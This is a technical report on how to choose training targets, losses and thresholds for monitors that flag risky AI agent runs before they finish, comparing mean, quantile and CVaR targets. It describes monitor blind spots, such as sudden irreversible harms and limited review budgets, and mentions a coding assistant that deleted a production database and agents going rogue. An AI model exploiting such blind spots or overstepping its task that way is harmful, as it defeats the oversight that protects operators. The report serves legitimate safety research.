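# Average-Outcome and Tail-Risk Training Targets for Early Warning Monitors of AI Behavior

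## What does an early warning monitor predict?

An early warning monitor is a model or rule that scores another AI system's behavior while it is still under way. It reads the unfinished output of a language model, or the steps an AI agent has taken so far, and returns a number for how badly the run may end. If the number is high enough, software stops the run or a person reviews it. Developers train most monitors, directly or in effect, to predict the average outcome or the probability of harm. Average harm can be low even when a small share of the possible endings is catastrophic. Developers could instead train a monitor to predict one of the quantities from statistics and finance that depend on the worst endings.

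This question matters in practice because agents now do consequential work with little supervision. On December 2, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organization inside the British government, published *Technical primer*, an introduction to monitoring. It lists critical national infrastructure, financial services and AI safety research as settings where agents may work, and says that monitoring can prevent harm by triggering automated safeguards or human review. It also says that many of the techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report that AISI released the same day, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. OpenAI already monitors its internal agents in several layers, which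 it describes in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

### From a prefix to an alarm

In July 2025 an AI coding assistant wiped a startup's production database during a routine migration. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) cites the case because the assistant's actions looked harmless until the damage was irreversible. Judging the run after it finished would have been too late to prevent this, so a monitor for such an agent has to work from the prefix, the part of the run it has received so far.

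*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple description of the procedure. The model responds to a user's prompt in steps, each of which may be a single token (a word or piece of a word), a step of reasoning, or a whole reply in a conversation. After each step t, the monitor receives everything up to that point and returns a score s(t). The alarm goes off the first time the score crosses a fixed threshold. The alarm can halt the model, trigger a stronger checker, or send the run to a person. In the paper, the score measures safety, so the alarm goes off when the score falls below the threshold. If a higher score instead means more harm, the alarm goes off when s(t) rises above the threshold.

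An early warning monitor scores a run before it ends, when the same prefix can still have many possible completions. A language model normally draws each token at random from a probability distribution, and the tools and websites that an agent uses may respond in different ways. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows two runs in which an agent tries to restore multimedia messaging on a phone. Both begin with the same diagnosis and data refill. In one run, the agent then checks the network settings and restores the service. In the other, it calls a tool that is not available, repeats repairs that do not help, and hands the problem off unresolved. A monitor that scores the shared opening has to give both runs the same score.

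Suppose every finished run gets a harm score, a number for how bad it was. A prefix can be completed in different ways, each with some probability, so it has a distribution of harm scores. Researchers can approximate this distribution by sampling completions, called rollouts, from the same prefix and scoring each one. A monitor that returns a single number has to summarize the distribution, and its training target is the summary it is trained to return.

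Some monitors that run on prefixes rate the run so far and do not forecast how it will end. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) presents one such monitor, TACIT, which reads a language model's internal states and gives each prefix the score it would give if the run had stopped there. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predictive monitoring, sets a harder task. It cuts each harmful run short before the first openly harmful action and tests whether a monitor can still tell where the run is heading. Human participants did well at this task, which suggests that the early steps carry information about the ending.

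### Training target, loss and threshold

The developers of a monitor choose what quantity the score should estimate (the training target), which formula penalizes wrong scores during training (the loss), and how high a score has to be to raise the alarm (the threshold). Discussions often conflate these three choices. In PrefixGuard, the target is the probability that the run will fail within a chosen number of further steps, such as three. The loss is binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty for predicted probabilities that grows steeply for confident wrong predictions. Huang and colleagues set the threshold using a separate set of successful runs, picking a value that should trigger the alarm on about 10% of them. Failure here means failing the task, which need not hurt anyone, but developers of a monitor for harm face the same three choices.

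The choice of loss determines the target of a forecast, even if no one chose that target deliberately. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, explains which target corresponds to each loss. A forecaster who wants the lowest squared error should report the mean. Under absolute error, the best report is the median, the value that half of the outcomes do not exceed. Other quantiles are the best reports under a piecewise linear loss that penalizes underestimates and overestimates at different rates.

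Gneiting's simulation shows how a mismatch between the error measure and the forecast target can reward a poor forecast. Three forecasters predict a volatile asset value that is usually small but occasionally large. The "statistician" knows the process that generates the data and forecasts the true mean each day. The "optimist" always answers 5, and the "pessimist" always answers 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician has the lowest squared error, 5.07 against the pessimist's 7.61, but the pessimist has a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. Harm scores are likely to be at least as lopsided, with many zeros and a few large values. A developer who trains a monitor with absolute error on such data may well get one that has a low loss but predicts almost no harm anywhere.

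Choosing a monitor's alarm threshold is a separate problem from prediction. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a page in the documentation of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, illustrates the difference with the weather, where the chance of rain tomorrow is a prediction and taking an umbrella is a decision. Two people can accept the same forecast and decide differently. Moving a monitor's threshold changes how often it raises an alarm but not the order of its scores. If a dangerous prefix scores below a harmless one, any threshold low enough to flag the dangerous prefix will also flag the harmless one.

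Schirmer and colleagues measured how much a monitor's performance depends on the score it uses. They tested monitors on catching a small language model's wrong solutions to mathematics problems, changing the score but keeping the same thresholding methods. With a separate verifier model built to judge steps of reasoning, the monitors caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions at a permitted false-alarm level of about 30%. With the language model's own token probabilities as the score, they caught around half.

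### Misses, false alarms and lead time

The miss rate is the share of harmful runs on which the monitor raises no alarm in time. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless runs on which it raises one. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that serve as monitors, uses the same definitions, except that its miss rate has no time limit. Lowering the alarm threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms.

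An alarm's reliability also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all runs that are harmful. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of harmful runs and 10% of harmless ones. Felicia and colleagues built a training set in which half of the runs are rogue, meaning that the agent departs from its authorized task in a way that causes or risks harm. On that set, 90% of the hypothetical monitor's alarms would be correct. Their test set has 639 rogue runs among 7,935, a base rate of 8.1%, and only 44% of the alarms would be correct there. If one run in 10,000 were harmful, about one alarm in 1,100 would be correct. Rare catastrophes have similarly low base rates, so a monitor for them needs either a very low false-alarm rate or a way to check its alarms with little effort.

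Lead time is the time between the alarm and the harm. A monitor with a low miss rate may still give little or no lead time if late alarms count as catches. Huang and colleagues compared PrefixGuard with older methods on four collections of agent tasks. Two of the older methods caught at least 81% of the failed runs on three of the four collections, but their alarms came just before the runs ended. In the phone example, PrefixGuard's first alarm came at step 13 of a failed run that ended at step 20. Predicting further ahead lengthened the lead time but did not always raise the share of failures caught, because many prefixes are then labeled "failure" while the failure is still far off.

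Researchers disagree on whether an alarm can come too early. Felicia and colleagues mark the first rogue step in each run and, with good reason, treat any alarm before it as false. One guardrail with 847 fixed rules flagged 86% of rogue runs, but over three quarters of its alarms went off on harmless code before any violation. *PreAct-Bench*, by contrast, aims for a correct warning before the first harmful step. *Agent Safety From Within* reports that a dangerous request can push the score over the threshold before the agent has done anything, and that the same kind of request appears in runs where the agent goes on to refuse. An alarm on such a prefix is a good forecast if the prefix really was riskier than others. Otherwise, it is right only by luck. The outcome of one run is not enough to tell whether the prefix was riskier, but many rollouts from the same prefix could be.

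### Mean, quantile and CVaR on three prefixes

Three invented prefixes illustrate how much the choice of target matters. Every completion of prefix A ends with harm 2. This might be an agent that is certain to annoy a customer. For prefix B, 1% of completions end with harm 100 and the rest with harm 0. This might be an agent with a small chance of permanently destroying a company's records. For prefix C, 10% of completions end with harm 30 and the rest with harm 0. This might be an agent with a moderate chance of causing a costly outage.

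| Prefix | Endings | Mean | 95% quantile | CVaR, worst 5% | CVaR, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | harm 2, always | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | harm 100 in 1%, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| C | harm 30 in 10%, otherwise 0 | 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The mean is the sum of each harm score multiplied by its probability, which for B is 0.01 × 100 = 1. A monitor trained to predict the mean has an expected-value target. If labelers record only whether harm occurred, each run scores 0 or 1 and the mean is the probability of harm. If any harm counts as 1, that probability is 100% for A, 10% for C and 1% for B. A monitor that predicted these probabilities would be perfectly calibrated, meaning that its predictions match the observed frequencies, and it would still rank B last.

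The 95% quantile is the smallest harm score that at least 95% of completions do not exceed. It is 30 for C, because only 90% of completions end at 0, and 0 for B, because 99% do. Like the mean, the 95% quantile therefore misses B's rare catastrophe and ranks C highest and B lowest of the three prefixes. B's quantile is 0 at every level up to and including 99%, and 100 at any level above that.

CVaR (conditional value at risk) is the average harm score over a stated worst share of completions. The worst 5% of B's completions consist of the 1% that end at 100 and 4% that end at 0, so their average is (1 × 100 + 4 × 0) / 5 = 20. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, explain how CVaR differs from a quantile using the example of a bank's investments. The quantile, which bankers call value at risk, is the smallest loss in the worst 5% of cases, while CVaR, also called expected shortfall,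 is the average loss in those cases. Two portfolios can therefore have the same quantile but very different losses beyond it.

CVaR at the 95% level is the average over exactly the highest 5% of the probability distribution. For B, that share includes only as many zeros as are needed to fill it. Acerbi and Tasche also warn against averaging all outcomes at or above the 95% quantile when many outcomes share one value, as B's zeros do. B's 95% quantile is 0, so this shortcut averages every completion and returns the plain mean of 1, which is too low. Averaging only the outcomes strictly above the quantile returns 100, which is too high.

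The mean, the quantile and CVaR lead to different alarms. A monitor that predicts the mean, with a threshold of 1.5, flags A and C but not B. To flag B, its operator has to lower the threshold below 1, at which point the monitor flags all three. A monitor that predicts CVaR of the worst 5%, with a threshold of 10, flags B and C but not A. The ranking also depends on the share of completions that CVaR covers. CVaR of the worst 100% is the mean, and as the share shrinks, B's CVaR passes A's at 50% and C's at about 3.3%. High quantiles and CVaR are both tail targets because the worst completions determine them, but they disagree completely on prefix B at the 5% level.

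The mean is still a reasonable target for an operator who cares only about total harm. Over 1,000 runs from each prefix, A produces about 2,000 units of harm and B about 1,000, so that operator should worry more about A. The case for a tail target rests on harms that do not add up in this way, such as an irreversible loss. But a tail target can make a monitor score worse on the usual statistics. Of every 100 runs that a monitor flags at prefix B, about 99 will end harmlessly, and a benchmark that judges each run by its own ending will count all of them as false alarms.

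## How is a monitor trained to predict the average outcome?

Developers have three main ways to train a monitor to predict the expected value, which is the average harm over all completions of a prefix. They can label every prefix with the final outcome of its run, sample rollouts from each prefix and average their harm scores, or use temporal-difference learning, which fits each prediction to the one that follows it. All three methods give the same prediction with unlimited data and a perfect fit, but when data is limited they differ in how much compute they need and how noisy their labels are. This noise matters a great deal when harm is rare.

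### Labeling prefixes with the final outcome

The simplest method needs only finished runs, each with a harm score. A developer cuts every run into prefixes, gives each prefix the harm score of the whole run, and trains the monitor to predict that label. Researchers in reinforcement learning call such labels Monte Carlo targets. In the phone-repair example from PrefixGuard, two runs share an opening, which gets the label 0 from the successful run and 1 from the failed one. If the monitor gives the opening a score of f, the total squared error is f² + (1 − f)², which is smallest when f is 0.5, the average of the two labels.

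The same thing happens with any distribution of outcomes. Let Y be the harm score at the end of the run and μ its mean over all completions of the prefix. The expected squared error of a score f is then

E[(f − Y)²] = Var(Y) + (f − μ)².

The monitor's score doesn't affect the variance of Y, so expected squared error is lowest when the score is μ. Prefix B has a 1% chance of harm 100, so its mean is 1 and its variance is 99. A score of 1 has an expected loss of 99, and a score of 0 has an expected loss of 100. A score of 20, which is B's CVaR for the worst 5%, has an expected loss of 460. Training with squared error pushes a monitor away from the tail value even if it starts there.

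Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, studied predictions made partway through a run. They defined a sequential Brier score as the mean squared difference between a prediction at step t and the yes/no outcome at the end. They proved that the predictor with the lowest score is the value function, which in reinforcement learning means the expected reward given what has happened so far. They worked with robots and predicted success, but the same proof applies to predicting harm.

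Cross-entropy has its minimum in the same place. If a share p of completions ends in harm, the expected loss of a score f is −p log f − (1 − p) log(1 − f). Its slope is zero when p/f = (1 − p)/(1 − f), which means f = p. Gneiting presents a general theorem, due to Savage, on which losses behave like this. Under mild conditions, they are exactly the Bregman functions, which have the form

φ(y) − φ(f) − φ′(f)(y − f)

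for some convex function φ. Choosing φ(y) = y² gives squared error. The standard scores for yes/no forecasts also belong to this class, because a probability of harm is itself a mean. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) still uses the same characterization. A developer who replaces squared error with cross-entropy changes how heavily training penalizes particular mistakes, but the target stays the same.

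Developers often give harmful runs extra weight because they have few of them, but this changes the training target. If each outcome Y has weight w(Y), Gneiting shows that squared error has its minimum at E[Y·w(Y)] / E[w(Y)] instead of E[Y]. For example, if harmful runs count ten times as much as harmless ones, a prefix with a true risk of 1% gets a score of about 9%. For yes/no harm, the order of the prefixes stays the same, but the scores are no longer probabilities. With graded harm scores, weights can also change the order, which makes them a crude tail target.

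Researchers have used final-outcome labels on language models for years, mostly to steer what a model writes. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) includes a method that samples responses from a base model and uses their final rewards to train a scorer for unfinished responses. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) notes that this loss is minimized by predicting the average reward over the base model's own completions. The target is therefore specific to one model. If a developer updates an agent or gives it new tools, the probabilities of its completions change, and a monitor trained on the old runs predicts the wrong average.

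### Averaging judged rollouts

A single run gives a prefix a label of 0 or 1 even if its true risk is 30%. Sampling several continuations of the prefix, called rollouts, reduces this noise. A judge marks each one safe or unsafe, and the share marked unsafe becomes the label. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to the first few words of a language model's response.

ProbGuard, a further-trained Qwen3 model, learned to predict the share of rollouts from a given prefix that would be unsafe. It was trained on prefixes of 5 to 15 tokens from three open models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model generated 16 rollouts of up to 512 tokens from each of its prefixes, and a separate judge model marked every rollout safe or unsafe. If 4 of the 16 were unsafe, the label was 0.25. Training used a cross-entropy loss. For each token of the prefix, ProbGuard receives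 the 50 most probable candidates with their probabilities, so its input includes words that the monitored model could easily have produced but did not. ProbGuard needs rollouts only for training, and its largest version scored 1,000 prefixes in about 36 seconds.

The researchers measured ProbGuard's Brier score and expected calibration error. Their Brier score is the mean squared difference between the prediction and the rollout share. For calibration error, they sorted the predictions into ten bins and averaged the gap between the mean prediction and the mean share in each bin. They tested 1,000 prompts from each of three safety datasets on each of the three models, with prefixes of 10 tokens. ProbGuard's Brier scores ranged from 0.004 to 0.069 and were the lowest of 14 methods in all nine combinations of dataset and model. Its calibration error ranged from 0.007 to 0.099 and was the lowest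 in eight of the nine. In the other, an older monitor called ShieldHead had a slightly lower error of 0.094. On average, ProbGuard's Brier score was 80% below that of the best competing method, and its calibration error was 72% below.

The square root of a Brier score roughly estimates the typical error, which here is between 7 and 26 percentage points. Some of this error comes from the labels. For Qwen3 on the PKU dataset, the researchers compared shares from 16 rollouts with shares from 128 and found a typical difference of 7 points. The square of that difference is 0.005, about a third of ProbGuard's Brier score of 0.014 in the same setting. Using 32 rollouts reduced the typical difference to under 5 points but required twice as much sampling.

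Most of the competing methods were never trained on the share of unsafe completions, so the comparison favors ProbGuard, but it is still informative about training targets. Huang, Yao and colleagues also trained a version of ProbGuard that received only the tokens, without the probabilities of the alternatives. On Qwen3 and PKU, its Brier score was 0.016, compared with 0.115 for the best existing monitor. In that setting, nearly all of the improvement seems to come from the rollout labels rather than the richer input.

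ProbGuard also did well as an early warning. The researchers tested it on Qwen3 with six jailbreak attacks, which trick a model into answering harmful requests. Without a defense, the attacks succeeded 54% of the time on one set of requests and 38% on another. When ProbGuard could stop the response after 10 tokens, they succeeded less than 1% of the time on both. All of these requests were harmful, so the test measures misses but not false alarms.

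These results are weak evidence about rare catastrophes. The researchers chose 3,000 harmful prompts for training and took their test prompts from the same safety datasets, where unsafe completions are common. If only one completion in 10,000 were harmful, a monitor that always predicted 0 would be useless, yet its Brier score would be at most about 0.0001, far better than any ProbGuard achieved. The labels are also too coarse for such risks, because sixteen rollouts can only give shares in steps of 6.25%. The judge also wrongly marked 5.8% of harmless responses as unsafe, so a prefix with no risk would get an average label of about 6%.

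Rollouts are also harder to obtain for agents than for chatbots. Continuing a text requires only computation, but continuing an agent's run 16 times from the same point requires an environment that can return to that state each time. A developer can reset a simulation this way, but can't undo emails that an agent has already sent.

### Fitting each prediction to the next

Temporal-difference learning gets more out of ordinary runs without any rollouts. The label for each prefix is the monitor's own score one step later, and only the completed run gets the real outcome as its label. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues use the loss

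(f(h_t) − f(h_{t+1}))² before the last step, and (f(h_T) − y)² at the last step,

where h_t is the prefix at step t, T is the last step and y is the outcome. During training, a frozen copy of the monitor supplies the later score, and the researchers update this copy from time to time. The score at the last step learns the outcome. The score one step earlier learns the average of the last-step scores that can follow it, and so on back to the start of the run. An average of averages, each weighted by its probability, is the overall average, so the target is again the mean.

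*On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) explains when temporal-difference learning is better than labeling prefixes with the final outcome. In its example, a shop tests 100 versions of a web page. Few visitors click through to the checkout, and few of those complete a purchase. Training on final-outcome labels estimates each page's sales from that page's visitors alone. Temporal-difference learning uses visitors from all 100 pages to estimate the purchase rate at the checkout, then multiplies that rate by each page's click rate.

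The same calculation applies to a rare catastrophe. Suppose an agent performs 100 kinds of task, with 1,000 runs of each. It obtains administrator rights in 1% of the runs, and 1% of those runs end in catastrophe. The data then contain about 1,000 runs with administrator rights and 10 catastrophes. At least 90 kinds of task have no catastrophe in their data, so training on final-outcome labels gives them an estimated risk of 0. A kind of task with one catastrophe gets an estimate of 0.1%, which is ten times too high. Temporal-difference learning first estimates the risk after the agent obtains administrator rights, which is 1%. It then uses that estimate to reach the correct risk of about 0.01% for every kind of task.

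This works only if the risk after obtaining administrator rights is the same for every task. Otherwise, pooling the data biases the estimates. The size of the benefit also depends on how often different runs pass through the same states. Cheikhi and Russo prove that, with enough data, the ratio of the two methods' mean squared errors equals a coefficient that measures this overlap. In one simulation with many shared states, temporal-difference learning reduced the mean squared error to about a fifth. When runs share no states before the end, the two methods give identical estimates.

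That is a problem for monitors that read text. A prefix contains the whole history of the run, so two runs that reach the same situation by different routes still have different prefixes. Cheikhi and Russo point out that the advantage disappears if the representation of a state keeps all of its history. Some of the advantage could return if a neural network learns to treat two such prefixes alike, but their theorem does not cover that case. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* also includes a temporal-difference method for text, which needs access to the base model during training because the label for a prefix depends on the base model's next-token probabilities.

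Experiments on robots by Francis-Meretzki and colleagues don't clearly favor either temporal-difference training or cross-entropy training on final outcomes for a monitor. They compared the two in up to six combinations of robot model and test environment. On tasks that were new to the monitor, temporal-difference training usually improved the Brier score, in one case from 0.34 to 0.19. They measured ranking by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. For a recurrent network that read the robot's action probabilities, temporal-difference training raised the AUC in all five combinations they could test. For a simpler network that read the robot model's internal features, it lowered the AUC in all six, even though it improved the Brier score in five. Better probabilities on average therefore did not guarantee a better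 ranking, which an alarm depends on.

### What an exact probability guarantees

One advantage of the mean is that when a monitor outputs the exact probability of harm for every prefix, the expected next value equals the present value. For example, a run might start at 0.001. At the next step, the agent asks for administrator rights with probability 1%, which raises the risk to 0.1. Otherwise the risk falls to 0. The expected next value is 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.001. The two values are equal at every step of every run because the present probability already takes into account everything that may happen next. A sequence with this property is called a martingale.

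By Ville's inequality, the probability that a martingale that is never negative ever reaches a level c is at most its starting value divided by c. For a run that starts with a 0.001 probability of harm, the chance of ever reaching an alarm threshold of 0.1 is therefore at most 0.001 / 0.1 = 1%. Of 100,000 such runs, 100 would be expected to end in harm. Every run that reaches 0.1 has at least a 10% chance of ending in harm at that point. If more than 1,000 runs reached 0.1, more than 100 would be expected to end in harm, which contradicts the starting probability.

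This guarantees an operator that at most one run in 100 sets off the alarm, and that at least one alarm in ten would be followed by harm if nobody intervened. The bound on alarms covers the whole run, however many steps it has, and becomes tighter as harm becomes rarer. If the starting risk is one in 10,000, at most one run in 1,000 sets off the alarm.

An exact monitor also flags every harmful run eventually, because the probability of harm rises past the 0.1 threshold to 1 once the harm has happened and is visible in the run. The alarm may come late, though, and how late depends on the run. In the example above, the request for administrator rights gives the operator some warning. In another run, the risk might stay at 0.001 until a single command deletes the database. The score would then jump to 1, and the alarm would come with no lead time. A lower threshold would help only if it flagged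 every run that starts at 0.001. The serious objection to an exact probability is therefore about harms that are both sudden and irreversible.

The same reasoning applies to the mean of graded harm scores if no score is negative. Prefix B's mean starts at 1, so it reaches 50 in at most 2% of runs. Quantiles have no such bound. B's 95% quantile starts at 0 but reaches 100 in the 1% of runs that end in catastrophe.

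### Value-filtered decoding

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) builds a practical system on this martingale property. The system checks each token before a language model adds it to a response. If the token would make the predicted risk of an unsafe response too high, the system draws another one rather than raising an alarm. After 40 failed attempts, it takes the candidate with the lowest predicted risk. With exact probabilities, this filter can never make responses less safe on average.

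The researchers wanted to limit needless interventions, which are changes to responses that would have been safe anyway. They score safety, but the bound is easy to restate for harm. Let q be the probability of harm at the start and u the highest risk that the filter allows. For a single prompt, the share of harmless responses that the filter changes is at most

((1 − u) / u) × (q / (1 − q)).

With q = 0.001 and u = 0.1, this is 9 × 0.001001, or about 0.9%.

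The proof compares the odds of harm at each step with the odds at the start. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the two equals the probability of the text so far among harmful responses divided by its probability among harmless ones. Among harmless responses, this ratio is a martingale that starts at 1. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 999 and must rise 111-fold to reach the threshold of 1 to 9. By Ville's inequality, this happens in at most 1/111 of harmless responses, the same 0.9%.

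The bound is much less useful when harm is common. On HH-RLHF, one of the paper's datasets, about 14% of the base model's responses were unsafe. A threshold of 0.5 then gives a bound of about 16%, and a threshold of 0.1 gives a bound above 100%, which is uninformative.

A more basic problem is that nobody knows the exact probability. Einbinder and colleagues estimate it with a small neural network that reads the language model's internal states, and they train this network by giving every token the label of the whole response. Errors in the estimate need not average out from one step to the next, so the martingale property can fail, and then the bound can fail too. Errors are also more likely to push the score over the threshold at some point in a longer response. Suppose that random errors do this at one token in 1,000, independently of each other. The filter would then have a 39% chance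 of intervening in a harmless response of 500 tokens, whatever the bound for the exact probability is.

Their estimates were far from exact. The network was good at ranking, with an AUC of about 0.94 to 0.96, but its expected calibration error was between 0.13 and 0.20. The loss function may partly explain this error. Because unsafe responses were rare, the researchers gave them more than twice the weight of safe ones and used focal loss, a version of cross-entropy that reduces the weight of examples the network already predicts well. A network that minimized this loss perfectly would give a prefix with a true risk of 1% a score of about 11%. This inflation doesn't harm the ranking, but Ville's inequality requires the actual probability.

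Einbinder and colleagues restore a guarantee with a conformal method, which sets the threshold on a separate set of safe responses and works even when the score is poorly calibrated. In their tests, the actual rate of needless interventions stayed close to the permitted rate, but safety improved only when they permitted many needless interventions. On HH-RLHF, the base model's responses were harmless 84% of the time. The figure was 83% when needless interventions were limited to 5% of safe responses, and about 94% when the limit was 45%, as measured by the same judge model that had labeled the training data.

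## When does the average hide a rare catastrophe?

A monitor that predicts average harm can miss a rare catastrophe because of its target, its threshold or its estimates. The average may rank a run that could end in catastrophe below one that would only cause a nuisance. The alarm threshold may be too high for a small risk, even if the monitor predicts that risk exactly. Or the monitor may estimate the risk as near zero because its training data contained too few catastrophes. Switching to a tail target mainly changes the ranking, and with exact predictions it can improve the ranking only when harm varies in severity, rather than simply occurring or not.

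### Yes/no harm

Suppose that labelers record only whether a run ended in catastrophe, so every finished run has a harm score of 0 or 1. Let p be the probability of catastrophe after a given prefix. This one number fixes the whole distribution of harm scores, so every possible target is a function of p. The CVaR of the worst share α of completions is

min(1, p/α).

If p is 1% and α is 5%, catastrophes make up a fifth of the worst 5% of completions, so CVaR is 0.2. If p is 5% or more, they are all catastrophes and CVaR is 1. The quantile at level 1 − α is 1 if p is above α and 0 otherwise.

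*Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) is a paper on planning under uncertainty. It derives the equivalent formula for runs that earn a fixed reward with some probability and otherwise nothing. It also proves that the mean, the CVaR and the entropic risk (which averages an exponential function of the outcome) never fall as that probability rises. The same holds for harm as p rises.

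A monitor that learned one of these targets perfectly would therefore never rank two prefixes in the opposite order from p, but it could give them the same score. With a worst share of 5%, prefixes with risks of 6% and 90% both have a CVaR of 1, so an operator with time for one review could not tell which is more urgent. The quantile is even coarser, and a perfect monitor for the 99.9% quantile would raise the same alarms as one that predicts p with an alarm threshold of 0.1%.

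Some risk measures rank a likely catastrophe as worse than a certain one, which is a bigger flaw than scoring them equally. Suppose a catastrophe counts as 1 and its absence as 0. If the target is the mean plus twice the variance, a certain catastrophe scores 1 and a 75% chance of catastrophe scores 1.125. Latha and colleagues prove their result for a mean-variance measure only when the size of the reward is suitably chosen.

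With yes/no labels, developers can do more by changing what counts as harm than by changing the target. For example, prefix A always leads to harm of 2, B leads to harm of 100 in 1% of completions, and C leads to harm of 30 in 10% of completions. If any harm is labeled 1, B ranks last. If only harm of 100 or more is labeled 1, B ranks first, because its probability is 1% and the others' is 0. Both cases use the same expected-value target.

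### Graded harm

Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, describes a trader who expected the market to rise but bet on a fall. The bet was consistent with the forecast because a fall, though less likely, could be very large. Similarly, a monitor that predicts only whether harm will occur leaves out how large the harm would be.

The mean of graded harm scores accounts for the size of a harm, but it trades size against probability at a fixed rate. A 1% chance of harm 100 counts the same as a certain harm of 1, which is why B ranks below the nuisance A. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, object to defining risk as probability times consequence for this reason. They define it as a list of scenarios, each with its probability and damage, and plot the list as a curve showing the probability of exceeding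 each level of damage. They argue that a single number cannot convey as much as this curve, an objection that also applies to a quantile or CVaR.

There is a limit to how much the mean can hide. *Risk averse single machine scheduling* (2017) includes a short proof that, for harm scores that are never negative, CVaR lies between the mean and the mean divided by the worst share:

mean ≤ CVaR ≤ mean / α.

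Prefix B is at the upper limit. Its mean is 1, and its CVaR is 1/0.05 = 20 for the worst 5% and 1/0.01 = 100 for the worst 1%. CVaR of the worst 5% can therefore reverse the order of two prefixes only if their means differ by a factor of 20 or less. An operator can also use the limit to control tail risk by setting a threshold on the mean. If every prefix with a mean above 0.5 sets off the alarm, the remaining prefixes all have a CVaR of at most 10 for the worst 5%. But this threshold also causes many alarms for minor harms, because a harm of 0.6 that is certain to happen sets off the alarm.

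Reversals also occur with less artificial distributions than B's. *Statistically Robust, Risk-Averse Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) tests methods for finding the best of several options from samples of their losses. In one test, the losses follow smooth distributions with heavy tails, so very large losses are rare but not negligible. One option has a mean loss of about 0.40 and a CVaR of 2.55, while the others have a mean of about 0.38 and a CVaR of 3. Someone minimizing average loss would choose one of the others, though the first option's CVaR is only modestly lower.

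### Thresholds and review budgets

A monitor can predict a 1% risk exactly and still give no warning. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that standard classifiers are designed to maximize accuracy, which amounts to using a threshold of 0.5. A run with a predicted risk of 1% falls below that threshold, so it doesn't set off the alarm.

The right threshold depends on costs. Suppose that a review costs r and always prevents the catastrophe, which would otherwise cost L. Reviewing a run costs r, and leaving it alone costs pL on average, so a review is worthwhile when

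p > r/L.

If a review causes half a unit of harm and a catastrophe causes 100, a review is worthwhile when the probability of catastrophe is above 0.5%. Prefix B is then worth reviewing. If reviewers catch only half of the catastrophes in the runs they read, the threshold doubles to 1%.

Elkan derives the general rule from four costs, one for each combination of decision and outcome. Many applications use a shorter formula, the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. For example, *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) replaces the threshold of 0.5 with this formula for alerts that cybersecurity staff review. The formula assigns no cost to a correct alarm, although reviewing any alarm takes up someone's time. With the numbers above, this omission lowers the threshold only from 0.5% to 0.4975%. Elkan uses the cost table of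 a well-known German credit dataset to show that the same kind of accounting error can matter more. The table assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same either way.

The harm from an error can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's credit card example, approving a fraudulent transaction costs its full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. Refusing a fraudulent transaction gains $20, and refusing a legitimate one loses $20. It is then best to refuse a $100 transaction if the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $10,000 transaction if it exceeds about 2%. An operator could likewise set a lower threshold for an agent that can delete a company's records than for one that works on a disposable copy.

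These thresholds require accurate probabilities. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) notes that a fixed cost-based threshold guarantees nothing about error rates if the probabilities are badly calibrated. One common source of error is a training set with far more harmful runs than the monitor will meet in use. Elkan's correction for this works if harmful runs look the same in training as in use, and harmless runs do too. Suppose that half of the training runs are harmful, but only one run in 100,000 is harmful in use. A training score of 99% then corresponds to a real risk of about 0.1%. The 0.5% threshold corresponds to a training score of 99.8%, so an operator who applied 0.5% directly to the uncorrected scores would get far too many alarms. Elkan generally advises training on the data as they are and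 taking costs into account only when making decisions.

Many developers set thresholds without weighing how harmful each kind of error is. Huang and colleagues, for example, chose the thresholds in ProbGuard's jailbreak tests by maximizing the F1 score, which treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

An operator may have a fixed number of reviews instead of a price per review. Suppose the operator can review 500 out of a million runs, of which ten on average would end in catastrophe. To catch all ten within that budget, a monitor could flag at most 490 of the 999,990 harmless runs, a false-alarm rate of 0.049%. At the 10% rate that PrefixGuard aimed for, the operator would have to review about 100,000 runs. Reviewing 500 runs at random would catch a catastrophe in about one of every 200 such batches.

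Suppose that 500 of the runs reach a prefix with a 1% risk of catastrophe, and the remaining 999,500 share the other five expected catastrophes, a risk of about 0.0005% each. A monitor that outputs these probabilities exactly raises no alarms at a threshold of 50% and misses all ten catastrophes. At a threshold of 0.5%, it flags only the 500 riskier runs and catches five. No choice of target would have caught the other five within the budget, because they come from runs that looked almost perfectly safe at the time.

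The cost of each policy follows from a formula that *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) derives for medical tests. If b is the share of runs that are harmful, the cost per run, apart from a constant that does not depend on the monitor, is

b × miss rate × (L − r) + (1 − b) × false-alarm rate × r.

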